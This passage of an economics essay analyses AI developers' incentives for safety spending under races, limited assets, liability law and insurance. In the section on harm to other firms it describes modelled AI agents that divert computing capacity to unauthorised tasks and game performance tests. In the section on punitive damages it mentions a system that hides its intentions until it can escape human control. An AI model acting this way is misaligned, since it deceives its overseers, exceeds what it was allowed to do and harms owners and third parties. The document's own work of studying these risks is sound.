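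How much this matters for AI depends partly on the number of careless rivals and the danger each one poses. In the airline example, more airlines make little difference because a transferred bag can reach only one of them. Going from two airlines to ten raises the lower threshold from 180 to 180.9. An AI accident that led to a general ban would be more like a virus in a computer network, another of Kunreuther and Heal's examples, because one failure could harm everyone. If ten rivals each have a 10% chance of ruining the industry, a developer's own precautions are worth about 35% of what they would be if its rivals were safe. If each rival's chance is 1%, the figure is about 90%.

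It also matters whether precautions use up money or a chance of winning. An airline that pays to screen bags has spent the money even if a rival's bag then destroys its plane. In Gan's model, a careful laboratory gives up only some of its chance of winning a prize, which would be worthless after a catastrophe. More danger from rivals therefore reduces what the laboratory gives up by being careful as much as what it gains, so the danger doesn't discourage care. Cheaper safety is thus most likely to tip a group when precautions use up money and rivals pose a large danger.

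### AI agents that harm other firms

Pinter's model of AI agents that divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks has a similar tipping point. Its economy has so many small firms that a firm responsible for a common loss bears almost none of it, as the one-Nth rule implies when N is very large.

The agents value their firm's profits, but also a score of their own, such as passing a performance test without doing the work the owner wanted. A common loss destroys profits but doesn't affect the score. So when agents across the economy divert more capacity, useful work becomes less rewarding than before relative to pursuing the score, and every agent has reason to divert still more. Falling wages counteract this by making the remaining useful work more profitable.

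In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy can settle at either of two outcomes. Agents divert about 3% of capacity and the probability of a common loss is about 14%, or they divert about 87% and the probability is about 99%. Cheaper safety here could mean a training technique that makes every agent care less about its score. If the economy were stuck at the higher level of diversion, reducing the weight agents put on their scores by 25% would still leave a high-diversion outcome possible. Reducing it by 30% would rule that outcome out, and the agents would divert nothing.

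Pinter cites a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to show that an agent's unauthorised actions can affect systems outside its own firm. It is less clear that actual economies are near a tipping point. To gauge this, Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates gave a single outcome with little diversion, and the common risk added little to that diversion. But their adverse scenarios implied much greater losses.

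## What if it harms the whole world?

A catastrophe that harmed the whole world could cost far more than any company owns. Once the damage exceeds what the developer has to lose, a worse catastrophe gives the developer no further reason to be careful. Beyond that point, a larger catastrophe increases both the expected harm and the value of getting the developer to reduce the risk.

### A limit on the developer's loss

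Let W be the developer's worth, meaning everything it could lose. If the total harm, D, is greater than W, the developer's share, α, is at most W/D. On a smaller scale, Shavell's injurer has $30,000 and faces a $100,000 liability, so α is at most 0.3.

In the one-developer model with an exponential curve, equilibrium risk is c/(αkD). Replacing α with W/D gives

p = c/(kW).

The size of the catastrophe has dropped out, so a catastrophe ten times as large brings ten times the expected harm.

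For each unit by which the price of safety falls, society now gains

x + (D/W − 1)/k.

The money saved, x, doesn't depend on D, but the second term, the harm avoided, grows with D. For a developer worth $100 billion, the second term is 9/k when a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and 99/k when it would cost $10 trillion. As before, a small price cut achieves nothing if the developer makes no effort, which happens here when W is below c/(kp₀).

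If customers leave and governments shut a developer down, its owners lose the company's whole value, even if it never compensates a victim. The prospect of that loss can make them careful.

### What a trillion-dollar company has to lose

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) gave a lower figure for the debut. On 3 December, with the share price at a record, *Anthropic's shares rise 6.3% to a new high* (National Business Daily, 2026) reported $1.57 trillion. The reports probably differ in which shares they count. The examples below use $1.75 trillion. Using the December figure would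 make Anthropic's share of the cost of the larger catastrophes about a tenth smaller.

Anthropic could in principle bear the full cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 seemed early on would cost much more. Jones reports an early estimate that the virus would kill 0.44% of people, and notes that American agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more. In a country of 340 million, that comes to 1.5 million deaths and a loss of about $15 trillion, of which Anthropic would bear at most 12%. If the loss were $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, its share would be at most 1.75%.

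Other ways of valuing a pandemic give smaller totals. An earlier paper by Hall, Jones and Klenow found that society would give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid Covid-19. For the United States, that is under $10 trillion even at today's incomes.

Anthropic was worth much less in February 2026, when its valuation was $380 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*). At that value, its share of the cost of the $15 trillion catastrophe would have been at most 2.5%.

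The table compares these two valuations with those of two much smaller, invented companies. As in the earlier worked example, the risk without safety effort is 10%, k is 1, and a new technique cuts the price of a unit of effort from $2 billion to $1 billion. In a catastrophe, each developer loses either its whole worth or the catastrophe's full cost, whichever is smaller.

| Developer's worth | Risk of a $15tn or $100tn catastrophe | Society's gain if harm is $1tn | If harm is $15tn | If harm is $100tn |
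|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.75tn | 0.11% → 0.06% | $4.2bn | $12.3bn | $61bn |
| $380bn | 0.53% → 0.26% | $4.9bn | $42bn | $265bn |
| $15bn | 10% → 6.7% | $33bn | $500bn | $3,300bn |
| $5bn | 10% → 10% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The company worth $15 billion produces the largest gains because the price cut leads it to start making some safety effort. The company worth $5 billion has too little to lose to make any effort at either price, even when $100 trillion is at stake.

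A small company may not be able to build anything that dangerous. But a lower starting risk also gives it less reason to spend on safety. If the starting risk were 1% instead of 10%, a developer would need to be worth $200 billion before it spent anything at the old price, and $100 billion at the new one. So a large company that cared only about its own losses could still do nothing about a 1% chance of a worldwide disaster.

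In this model, the rise in Anthropic's value between February and November would have reduced the risk it accepts by almost four-fifths. Expected harm would have fallen by the same proportion only if D, the damage from a catastrophe, had stayed constant. If Anthropic had become more valuable by building systems that could do proportionately more damage, expected harm would not have changed.

The company's market value is also far more than it could pay out. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $94 billion, which Cirrone and Chu describe as covering about one year of computing costs. Most of the rest of the $1.75 trillion reflects expected profits, which would vanish in a catastrophe, when victims would need the money.

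### Larger catastrophes make mistakes costlier

The gains in the table are for a developer that doesn't respond to cheaper safety by building a more powerful system. If the developer does respond this way, a limit on its losses can make the result much worse.

In the earlier example, where a developer chooses how powerful a system to build, doubling the quality of safety technology cost society $1.6 billion. The developer had $2 billion to lose, and a catastrophe cost $22 billion. If the catastrophe cost $220 billion instead, the developer would make the same choices, but society would lose $26.4 billion.

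If performance had already been at its ceiling, the same improvement in technology would have been worth $2.9 billion to society in the smaller catastrophe and $27.6 billion in the larger one. So the less a developer has to lose relative to the harm it could cause, the more important it is to know whether the developer can turn extra safety into extra power.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a related problem in which firms ignore part of the damage a new technology may do. Society can learn about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually at first. If the potential damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption. A developer with a fixed amount to lose has the opposite incentive, because faster growth raises its profits but not its maximum loss.

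### Does fear of extinction make developers careful?

In an extinction, the people who run the company would die along with everyone else. Its accounts leave out this loss, but the risk of it could give the company's leaders a strong reason to be cautious.

At $10 million a life, though, the deaths of 5,000 staff would add only $50 billion to Anthropic's loss of $1.75 trillion. In the table's example, this would lower the risk the company accepts at the old price of safety only from 0.114% to 0.111%.

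Individual employees might disagree with other shareholders. Suppose an employee owns $1 million of the company's shares and values their own life at $10 million. Extinction would cost them eleven times as much as the company's collapse, while safety spending would barely reduce the value of their shares. They would want the company to bring the risk down to about 0.01%. An executive with billions of dollars in shares would have much less reason to disagree with other shareholders, unless they also valued their own life at billions.

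The public's stake is far larger than the company's. Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. The company and its staff would pay at most $18 billion to avoid a 1% risk of extinction, about one 1,900th of that amount. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even without counting any benefit to future generations.

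But people also accept risks for large enough rewards. Jones's standard valuation makes an American's remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption. Suppose an American has 40 years left and AI would immediately double their income for life. On that valuation, if every doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they would accept up to roughly a 13% chance of extinction in exchange. For a tenfold rise in income, they would accept up to about 34%.

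The highest risk the person would take rather than do without AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under another common assumption, in which the benefit of an extra dollar falls by three-quarters when income doubles, that limit is 10% for a doubling of income and 17% for a tenfold rise. Even unlimited wealth wouldn't justify a risk above 18%. Below these limits, the person would still want any safety measure that was worth more to them than it cost.

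AI might also lengthen people's lives, which could make someone who fears death more willing to take risks. If a person with 40 years left expected successful AI to give them 400, and cared only about the expected number of years, they would accept a risk of up to 90%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to reach advanced capabilities quickly and then pause briefly.

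Concern for their own lives therefore doesn't reliably make developers more careful than their financial stakes alone would. It gives them a reason to buy cheap precautions, but it may also give them one to hurry, particularly if they are old or ill.

### How much a little altruism would change

Concern for other people can have a larger effect, because extinction would kill so many of them. At $10 million a life, the loss is about $80,000 trillion. If Anthropic's leaders gave each dollar of harm to strangers 0.1% of the weight they gave a dollar of their own losses, extinction would count as a loss of about $82 trillion to them instead of $1.8 trillion.

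In the same example, at the old price of safety, this small concern for strangers would cut the risk the developer accepts from 0.11% to 0.0024%, and expected harm from $89 trillion to $2 trillion. Halving the price would prevent about $44 trillion of expected harm if the developer were wholly selfish, but only about $1 trillion if they had this concern. Cheaper safety would still be valuable, but the altruistic developer would already have taken most of the precautions that the technique would lead a selfish one to take.

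The same slight concern would barely matter in the $15 trillion catastrophe, where it would add $13 billion to a private loss of $1.75 trillion. It matters in an extinction because the harm to strangers is tens of thousands of times the company's own worth. It also undoes the effect of the limit on losses. As the catastrophe gets larger, the developer's concern grows with it, so expected harm levels off at about $2 trillion instead of rising forever. (These figures assume that the exponential curve holds at very low risks, which is doubtful if part of the danger can't be removed at any price.)

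A lone developer with this concern would do more safety work, but one racing against others might conclude that everyone would be safer if it won.

### When states race

The players in Tan's model are states, and he has the United States and China in mind. States would bear a much larger share of a worldwide catastrophe than any company would. Those two countries have about 4% and 17% of the world's people, so their shares of the deaths in an extinction would be thousands of times Anthropic's. Yet Tan finds that states deploy too early even when each bears half of the joint loss.

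Suppose each of two states can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a cost of $100 billion. The system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it isn't, each state loses $1,000 billion, whichever deployed it. The first to deploy gets all the benefits. In Tan's formulas, the states race to deploy as soon as AGI is worth $125 billion to the winner. But the winner doesn't expect to gain overall until AGI is worth $375 billion, and the two states together don't until it is worth $625 billion.

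If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the states would still deploy when AGI was worth $125 billion, although deployment wouldn't benefit them jointly until AGI was worth $5,125 billion. Each state expects the other to deploy if it waits, so waiting doesn't protect it from the catastrophe.

Better safety still helps in this example. If it raised the chance of safe deployment from 80% to 90%, the states would jointly gain from any AGI worth more than $333 billion. They would deploy a $400 billion AGI either way, but their joint expected result would improve from a loss of $180 billion to a gain of $60 billion. Better safety would also make them slightly hastier, because the winner would be more likely to collect the prize. They would deploy once AGI was worth $111 billion instead of $125 billion, and deployments between those values would be harmful. Above $125 billion, better safety would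 reduce the risk of deployments that would have happened anyway, and that benefit grows with the size of the catastrophe.

The race gets worse if each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state believes its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 75%. Deploying first then seems to save it $50 billion in expected losses, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The state would deploy if AGI was worth at least $62.5 billion. If each state's loss in a catastrophe were $2,000 billion, it would deploy even if AGI was worth nothing. Both states may reason this way, although they can't both be right. Tan argues that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified racing on similar grounds.

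Sharing the benefits of safe AGI would reduce the pressure to deploy early. In the first example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of those benefits would stop the states from deploying before it was in their joint interest. The guarantee would have to be credible to a state that had just lost the race.

Tan discusses a less pessimistic 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the expected cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Players in that model choose whether to race at all, while Tan's are already racing. A very large potential loss might therefore help to prevent a race, even if it does little to stop one that has already started.

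### When companies race at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but it has less left for safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. By contrast, in Polborn's earlier model, where danger came from crossing an unknown threshold, more players led to more caution.

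A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $1 trillion and a 40% chance of earning the winner $1 trillion. The winner's expected loss is $200 billion, while each other firm's is $600 billion. Every firm would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each firm would rather be the winner.

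Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to lower the chance that AGI ends in disaster. When there are more, that chance rises. Government subsidies for developers could therefore reduce the risk in a concentrated industry but increase it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

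Cheaper safety makes safety a better purchase relative to speed, which extra resources alone would not do. But it also lets a firm achieve the same safety for less, and a firm in a crowded race might spend much of the saving on going faster. If so, cheaper safety could help less than the one-developer model predicts in crowded races, where firms leave the most risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to go slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect. Their model offers one explanation of why company leaders might ask for regulation while continuing to race, since under a common rule none of them would have to slow down alone.

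Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a firm that compares the percentage by which further development would raise its future profits with the chance that it would destroy them. If another month of work would raise all future profits by 2%, the firm will accept a risk of ruin of up to about 2% for that month. The limit is the same for a firm worth $1 billion and one worth $1 trillion, because the larger firm has more to gain as well as more to lose. A higher valuation makes a developer more careful when safety costs a fixed amount of money, as in the formula c/(kW), but not when caution means slower growth.

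If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk outweighs this gain. They may race until disaster is certain if they find out too slowly, or if each has too little trust that the other is rational. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that if the danger from going too far is low enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

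## How far can liability law raise the developer's share?

Courts can raise a developer's share of catastrophe costs by making it compensate the people it harms. Under strict liability the developer pays however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it was less careful than the law requires.

Strict liability raises the developer's share, α, towards 1, and α reaches 1 if victims recover every dollar they lose. Under negligence, a developer owes the same damages if it falls short of the standard of care, but owes no damages if it meets the standard. Its share then comes only from other losses, such as lost customers.

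### Why a 37% share can be enough

Suppose courts set the standard at the level of safety effort that is best for society. In the one-developer model with an exponential curve, this is the effort that a developer with a full share would choose, (1/k) · ln(kp₀D/c). Suppose also that damages are the developer's only possible loss. Meeting the standard then costs

(c/k) · ln(kp₀D/c).

A developer that falls short bears a share α of the harm and chooses the effort that suits it best, (1/k) · ln(αkp₀D/c). The remaining risk is c/(αkD), so its expected damages are αD times this, or c/k. Its total cost is

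(c/k) · [ln(αkp₀D/c) + 1].

The first expression exceeds the second by (c/k) · (−ln α − 1). Meeting the standard is therefore the cheaper choice when ln α is at least −1, which means

α ≥ 1/e, or about 37%.

The price of safety, the starting risk and the size of the catastrophe have all dropped out. (If the first bit of effort is worth less than e, or about 2.7, times its price to society, an even smaller share is enough.)

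In the earlier worked example, with safety effort at the old price of $2 billion a unit, the best standard for society is 3.9 units, which cost $7.8 billion. For a developer that would pay 40% of the damages, falling short would cost $8.0 billion in total, so it meets the standard and leaves a risk of 0.2%. Under strict liability, it would leave a risk of 0.5%. For a developer that would pay 30%, falling short would cost only $7.4 billion in total, so it ignores the standard and leaves a risk of 0.67% under either rule.

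Negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive to take care here, because a little more care can meet the legal standard and free it from all liability. Under strict liability, the same care only makes it less likely that the developer will have to pay damages. Shavell proved more generally that, as injurers' assets increase, they start to meet the negligence standard before those assets equal the harm they could cause.

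Shavell's proof assumes that care is burdensome but doesn't use up money. When care does cost money, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence, according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002). Victims can't collect money that a company has already spent on precautions, so precautions are cheaper for a company that a judgment would bankrupt. In the one-developer model, this discount equals the probability of catastrophe, so it would usually be small.

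A bigger problem is that a catastrophe might ruin the developer even if no court held it liable. Suppose a developer would lose business worth 10% of the total harm, whether or not it met the standard. By the same calculation, it meets the standard only if damages would bring its total share to at least 41%. If lost business alone would take everything it has, damages can't add to its loss, and neither liability rule gives it any further reason to be careful.

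### When cheaper safety meets a fixed standard

A developer that already meets the standard pays no damages, so it has no reason to do more. If safety gets cheaper, this developer saves money, but the risk falls only if courts raise the standard.

The table shows that, in the worked example, the best standard for society rises from 3.9 to 4.6 units of effort when the price of a unit falls from $2 billion to $1 billion.

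| Share of damages the developer would pay | Risk under strict liability | Negligence, standard unchanged | Negligence, standard raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.2% → 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% → 0.2% | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.2% → 0.1% |
| 30% | 0.67% → 0.33% | 0.67% → 0.2% | 0.67% → 0.33% |
| 10% | 2% → 1% | 2% → 1% | 2% → 1% |

If the standard stays the same, halving the price of safety lowers the share of damages at which developers comply from 37% to 18%. The developer that would pay 30% therefore ignored the standard at the old price but meets it at the new one, and its risk falls to 0.2% without any action by the courts. If courts raise the standard to 4.6 units, the developer ignores it again and buys only enough safety to bring its risk down to 0.33%. So raising the standard lowers the risk from developers that can pay most of the damages, but may increase it from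 those that can't.

An outdated standard costs society little at first if the developer meets it. Failing to raise the standard after the price of safety halves wastes about $0.3 billion, compared with the $3.9 billion the developer saves. If the price fell to a hundredth of its old level, the same failure would waste $1.9 billion.

Negligence has another weakness if the developer can use cheaper safety to build a more powerful system. Courts usually judge how carefully a company carried out an activity, and Shavell notes that injurers who take due care don't pay for the losses the activity still causes. A developer that meets the standard may therefore choose how powerful a system to build as if its share were zero. In the earlier model, a developer with a zero share accepts a 50% risk of catastrophe. Strict liability affects both how careful the developer is and how powerful a system it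 builds. Negligence could also affect both, but only if courts found that releasing a very powerful system was itself careless.

### Why developers may not pay

A judgment-proof developer, one that can't pay the damages a court would award, can lose only what it owns. This cap matters less under negligence than under strict liability, at least for moderately large catastrophes. Under negligence, a developer worth $1.75 trillion would meet the standard of care for any catastrophe costing up to about $4.8 trillion, if damages were its only loss.

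Companies can also put their assets out of victims' reach. A developer could run its most dangerous projects through a subsidiary that owns very little. Or it could borrow against everything it owns, so that lenders get paid before victims. In the online appendix to *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, the economist Judson Boomhower explains that any firm could eliminate its exposure to liability this way if secured lenders were paid first. In the Texas oil industry, however, the state's claim for environmental costs ranks ahead of theirs.

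Shavell discusses several remedies. Courts can hold a parent company responsible for its subsidiary, which helps if the parent has assets and can control what the subsidiary does. Regulators can require precautions directly, although a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining harm. Prison sentences can deter people who have little money to lose, but imprisonment is costly.

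Governments can also require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may shut out companies whose activities are worthwhile. A chemical plant that could cause $2 million of harm might have expected losses of only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some companies that would gladly pay $100,000 to operate. (Compulsory insurance avoids some of this problem but creates others.)

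A developer that can afford to pay for a harm may still avoid liability if nobody can prove that it caused the harm. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this problem from inability to pay, though economists have often treated the two as equivalent. The distinction affects the remedy. If victims have a 25% chance of tracing a harm to a wealthy developer, courts can restore its full share by multiplying damages by four. A larger award would not raise the developer's share if it could pay for only 25% of the harm.

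Under negligence, victims must also prove that the developer was careless. Suppose they have a 70% chance of proving who caused the harm and, if they do, a 50% chance of proving carelessness. The developer then expects to pay 35% of the damages. This is just under the 37% threshold, so in the worked example at the old price, the developer ignores the standard and leaves a risk of 0.57%. Strict liability would double its expected share to 70% and cut the risk to 0.29%. But if victims had better access to the developer's records and could prove carelessness 60% of the time, the expected share under negligence would be 42%. The developer would then meet the standard, and the risk would fall to 0.2%. Where proof is the main obstacle, making developers disclose evidence could therefore reduce risk more than switching to strict liability.

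Harm spread thinly over many people may never reach a court. If an AI system caused an outage that cost 50 million people $100 each, the total would be $5 billion, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $100. Class actions, in which many victims sue together, partly solve this, but they don't help if the developer is in a country that won't enforce the judgment, or if the culprit is an anonymous person who modified a freely downloadable model.

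### Collecting damages before the catastrophe

After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no functioning courts, or no survivors to bring a lawsuit. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost.

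Courts would award punitive damages after near-misses. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes near-misses as harms small enough for the developer to pay for, but whose circumstances suggest they could easily have been much worse. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an AI system that reveals its misalignment by causing limited harm, so that people can reprogram it or shut it down. A system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it could escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover only the limited harm.

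In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil aims to make developers' expected payments roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system has a 1% chance of causing a $15 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $150 billion. It also has a 50% chance of first causing a near-miss that does $100 million of damage. A punitive award of $300 billion after a near-miss would make the developer's expected payment $150 billion, matching the expected harm.

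A developer worth $1.75 trillion could pay at most 12% of the cost of a catastrophe after it happened. Damages for near misses could raise its expected share to 100%, because it would pay a smaller amount much more often. In general, paying before a catastrophe raises the limit on a developer's share from W/D to W/(pD), where W is the developer's worth, D is the cost of the catastrophe, and p is its probability. If p is 1%, the limit is a hundred times higher.

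Even this limit is low for human extinction. At the earlier figure of $80,000 trillion for the harm from extinction, a 1% risk is an expected harm of $800 trillion. The same developer could expect to pay at most 0.2% of that, even if it were certain to have a near-miss and lose everything it owned.

Developers might also respond by preventing near-misses without preventing catastrophes. In the example, a developer that eliminated near-misses would cut its expected punitive payment from $150 billion to zero, while the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1%. Weil agrees that this is a danger. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that the size of the award should depend heavily on how closely the risk of the smaller harm is linked to the risk of catastrophe. Courts would award large punitive damages for a harm only if the best ways of preventing it would also make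 a catastrophe less likely.

That reply improves the incentives for some dangers but doesn't cover others. Weil accepts that his scheme can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. An AI system that hides its intentions until it can take control might never cause a near-miss, and he isn't sure any politically viable policy would do much about such risks.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. With so much money at stake, each side would have a strong incentive to hire experts who favoured it. Weil hopes that technical safety researchers can provide a basis for these estimates. The scheme could be useful even if some estimates were far off, because courts now usually award nothing for the uncompensated risk. But an estimate that ignored a developer's precautions would not reward the developer for taking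 them.

American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The award in the example is 3,000 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $900 million, and the developer's expected punitive payment would then be only 0.3% of the expected harm from the catastrophe.

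### What happened when Texas made oil companies post bonds

Nobody has tested liability for AI catastrophes, but Texas has changed how much oil and gas companies can avoid paying through bankruptcy. Boomhower (2019) studied the results in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. A producer that goes bankrupt can leave behind unsealed "orphan wells", which may leak into groundwater. In 2001, the state passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond or similar guarantee towards the costs of such wells.

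Companies had to comply when they renewed their annual operating licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose when the rule applied to them. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that had posted bonds with similar ones that hadn't yet, in the same month and at the same oil price.

About 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, compared with 8% the next year, according to the appendix. Among the largest fifth, 7% left in the first year and 4% in the second. Overall, the rule seems to have raised the proportion of producers leaving by five to seven percentage points. The smallest 80% of producers also cut production by about 5% on average.

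Departing companies orphaned about 0.08 wells for each lease they operated before the change and about 0.025 after it. The total number of wells they orphaned fell from about 16 a month to three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 24%, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the rest. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he compared the statewide rate before and after June 2001. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison to account for industry-wide changes, he estimated that the rate fell by 51%.

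The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that large companies' violations barely changed. These companies already had enough assets to pay for most of the damage they might do, so the bond added little to their share. Small companies improved as a group partly because those with the worst records left, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Violations therefore fell both because companies took more care and because the mix of companies drilling changed. Shavell's theory predicts both effects, and both are benefits of raising the share, but only the increase in care means that a given company became safer.

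The Texas rule worked on harms that a guarantee could plausibly cover. Boomhower roughly estimates that an orphan well causes $120,000 in damage, mostly by contaminating groundwater. Even so, the bonds don't always cover the cost. Their size depends on the number of wells, and the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* describes a later wave of bankruptcies that left the public facing the cost of sealing abandoned wells. In one year of the pandemic, 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in the state.

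Companies may also pass their liabilities to owners with fewer assets. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-value wells are especially likely to move to low-value companies. Transferred wells produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be sealed. An AI developer could similarly shed liability by selling an old model to a company with few assets, unless the law kept the original developer responsible.

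### What the law covers in December 2026

In the United States, people harmed by an AI system mostly depend on ordinary state tort law for compensation. Anyone who suffers physical injury or property damage, including a bystander, can sue for negligence, but courts usually don't compensate bystanders for purely financial losses. An AI-caused shutdown of payment systems could therefore cost the public far more than it cost the developer. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the need to prove negligence and the limits on punitive damages as the two main weaknesses of current law as a check on AI risk.

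American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would extend strict liability to the most powerful AI models. It would apply if at least 100 people die, 500 are seriously injured, property damage reaches $1 billion or critical infrastructure is significantly disrupted, either in one event or through connected or separate harms over a year. Victims could sue together, and developers couldn't use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies. If several frontier developers contributed to the harm, victims could collect the full amount from any of them.

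The model bill would raise a developer's share most for catastrophes that large developers can afford, those costing between $1 billion and perhaps one or two trillion dollars. Most near-misses would fall below the bill's thresholds and remain under existing law. For catastrophes that cost far more than the thresholds, a developer's limited assets would again keep its share low.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if nobody was negligent. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Any injured individual can claim, whether or not they bought the product, but companies can't. If an AI system disabled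 a hospital's computers, injured patients might have a claim, but the hospital couldn't claim for its own losses under the directive.

Claimants must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence could matter a lot for AI, since researchers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

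The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims bring negligence claims. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such rules after incidents involving AI agents, including harm during testing. If a model still in testing is not yet on the market, the Product Liability Directive wouldn't cover the damage it causes.

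Several American proposals focus on people who never agreed to deal with the developer. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This could cover a company whose systems an AI agent broke into while doing another task for its user. It seems the draft would not cover harm that the user intended, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

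*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes another House draft, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators wants to go further for misuse and attacks by rogue agents, holding the makers and users of advanced models both civilly and criminally liable. Criminal penalties would affect even people who expect their company to be bankrupt before victims can collect.

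Other proposals would limit what developers owe or how states can regulate them. A draft federal law from June 2026 would block state rules on developing frontier models for three years. It would leave state product liability in place, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, so injured people could still sue.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would offer AI developers protection from lawsuits if they disclose how they trained and evaluated their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The bill concerns AI used in high-stakes professions, so it would mainly reduce claims against developers by those professionals' clients. In the one-developer model, the protection works like a negligence rule with disclosure as the standard of care. Developers would disclose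 because it is cheap, and liability would then give them no reason to spend more on safety, however cheap safety became. Disclosure could still help if professionals used the information to avoid unsafe systems.

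## What does insurance do to the developer's share?

A developer that might have to pay damages can buy insurance against them. The insurer then pays the victims, which gives the developer less reason to prevent an accident, an effect economists call moral hazard. But insurers may charge careless developers more, and a developer that could never pay the damages may be able to pay the premium. Insurance can therefore raise or lower the developer's share of catastrophe costs.

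An insured developer pays its premium whether or not an accident happens. Its safety effort depends on its marginal share, which is how much its own expected costs fall when it prevents a dollar of expected harm. Without insurance, the marginal share is the developer's share, α.

### A premium that ignores care

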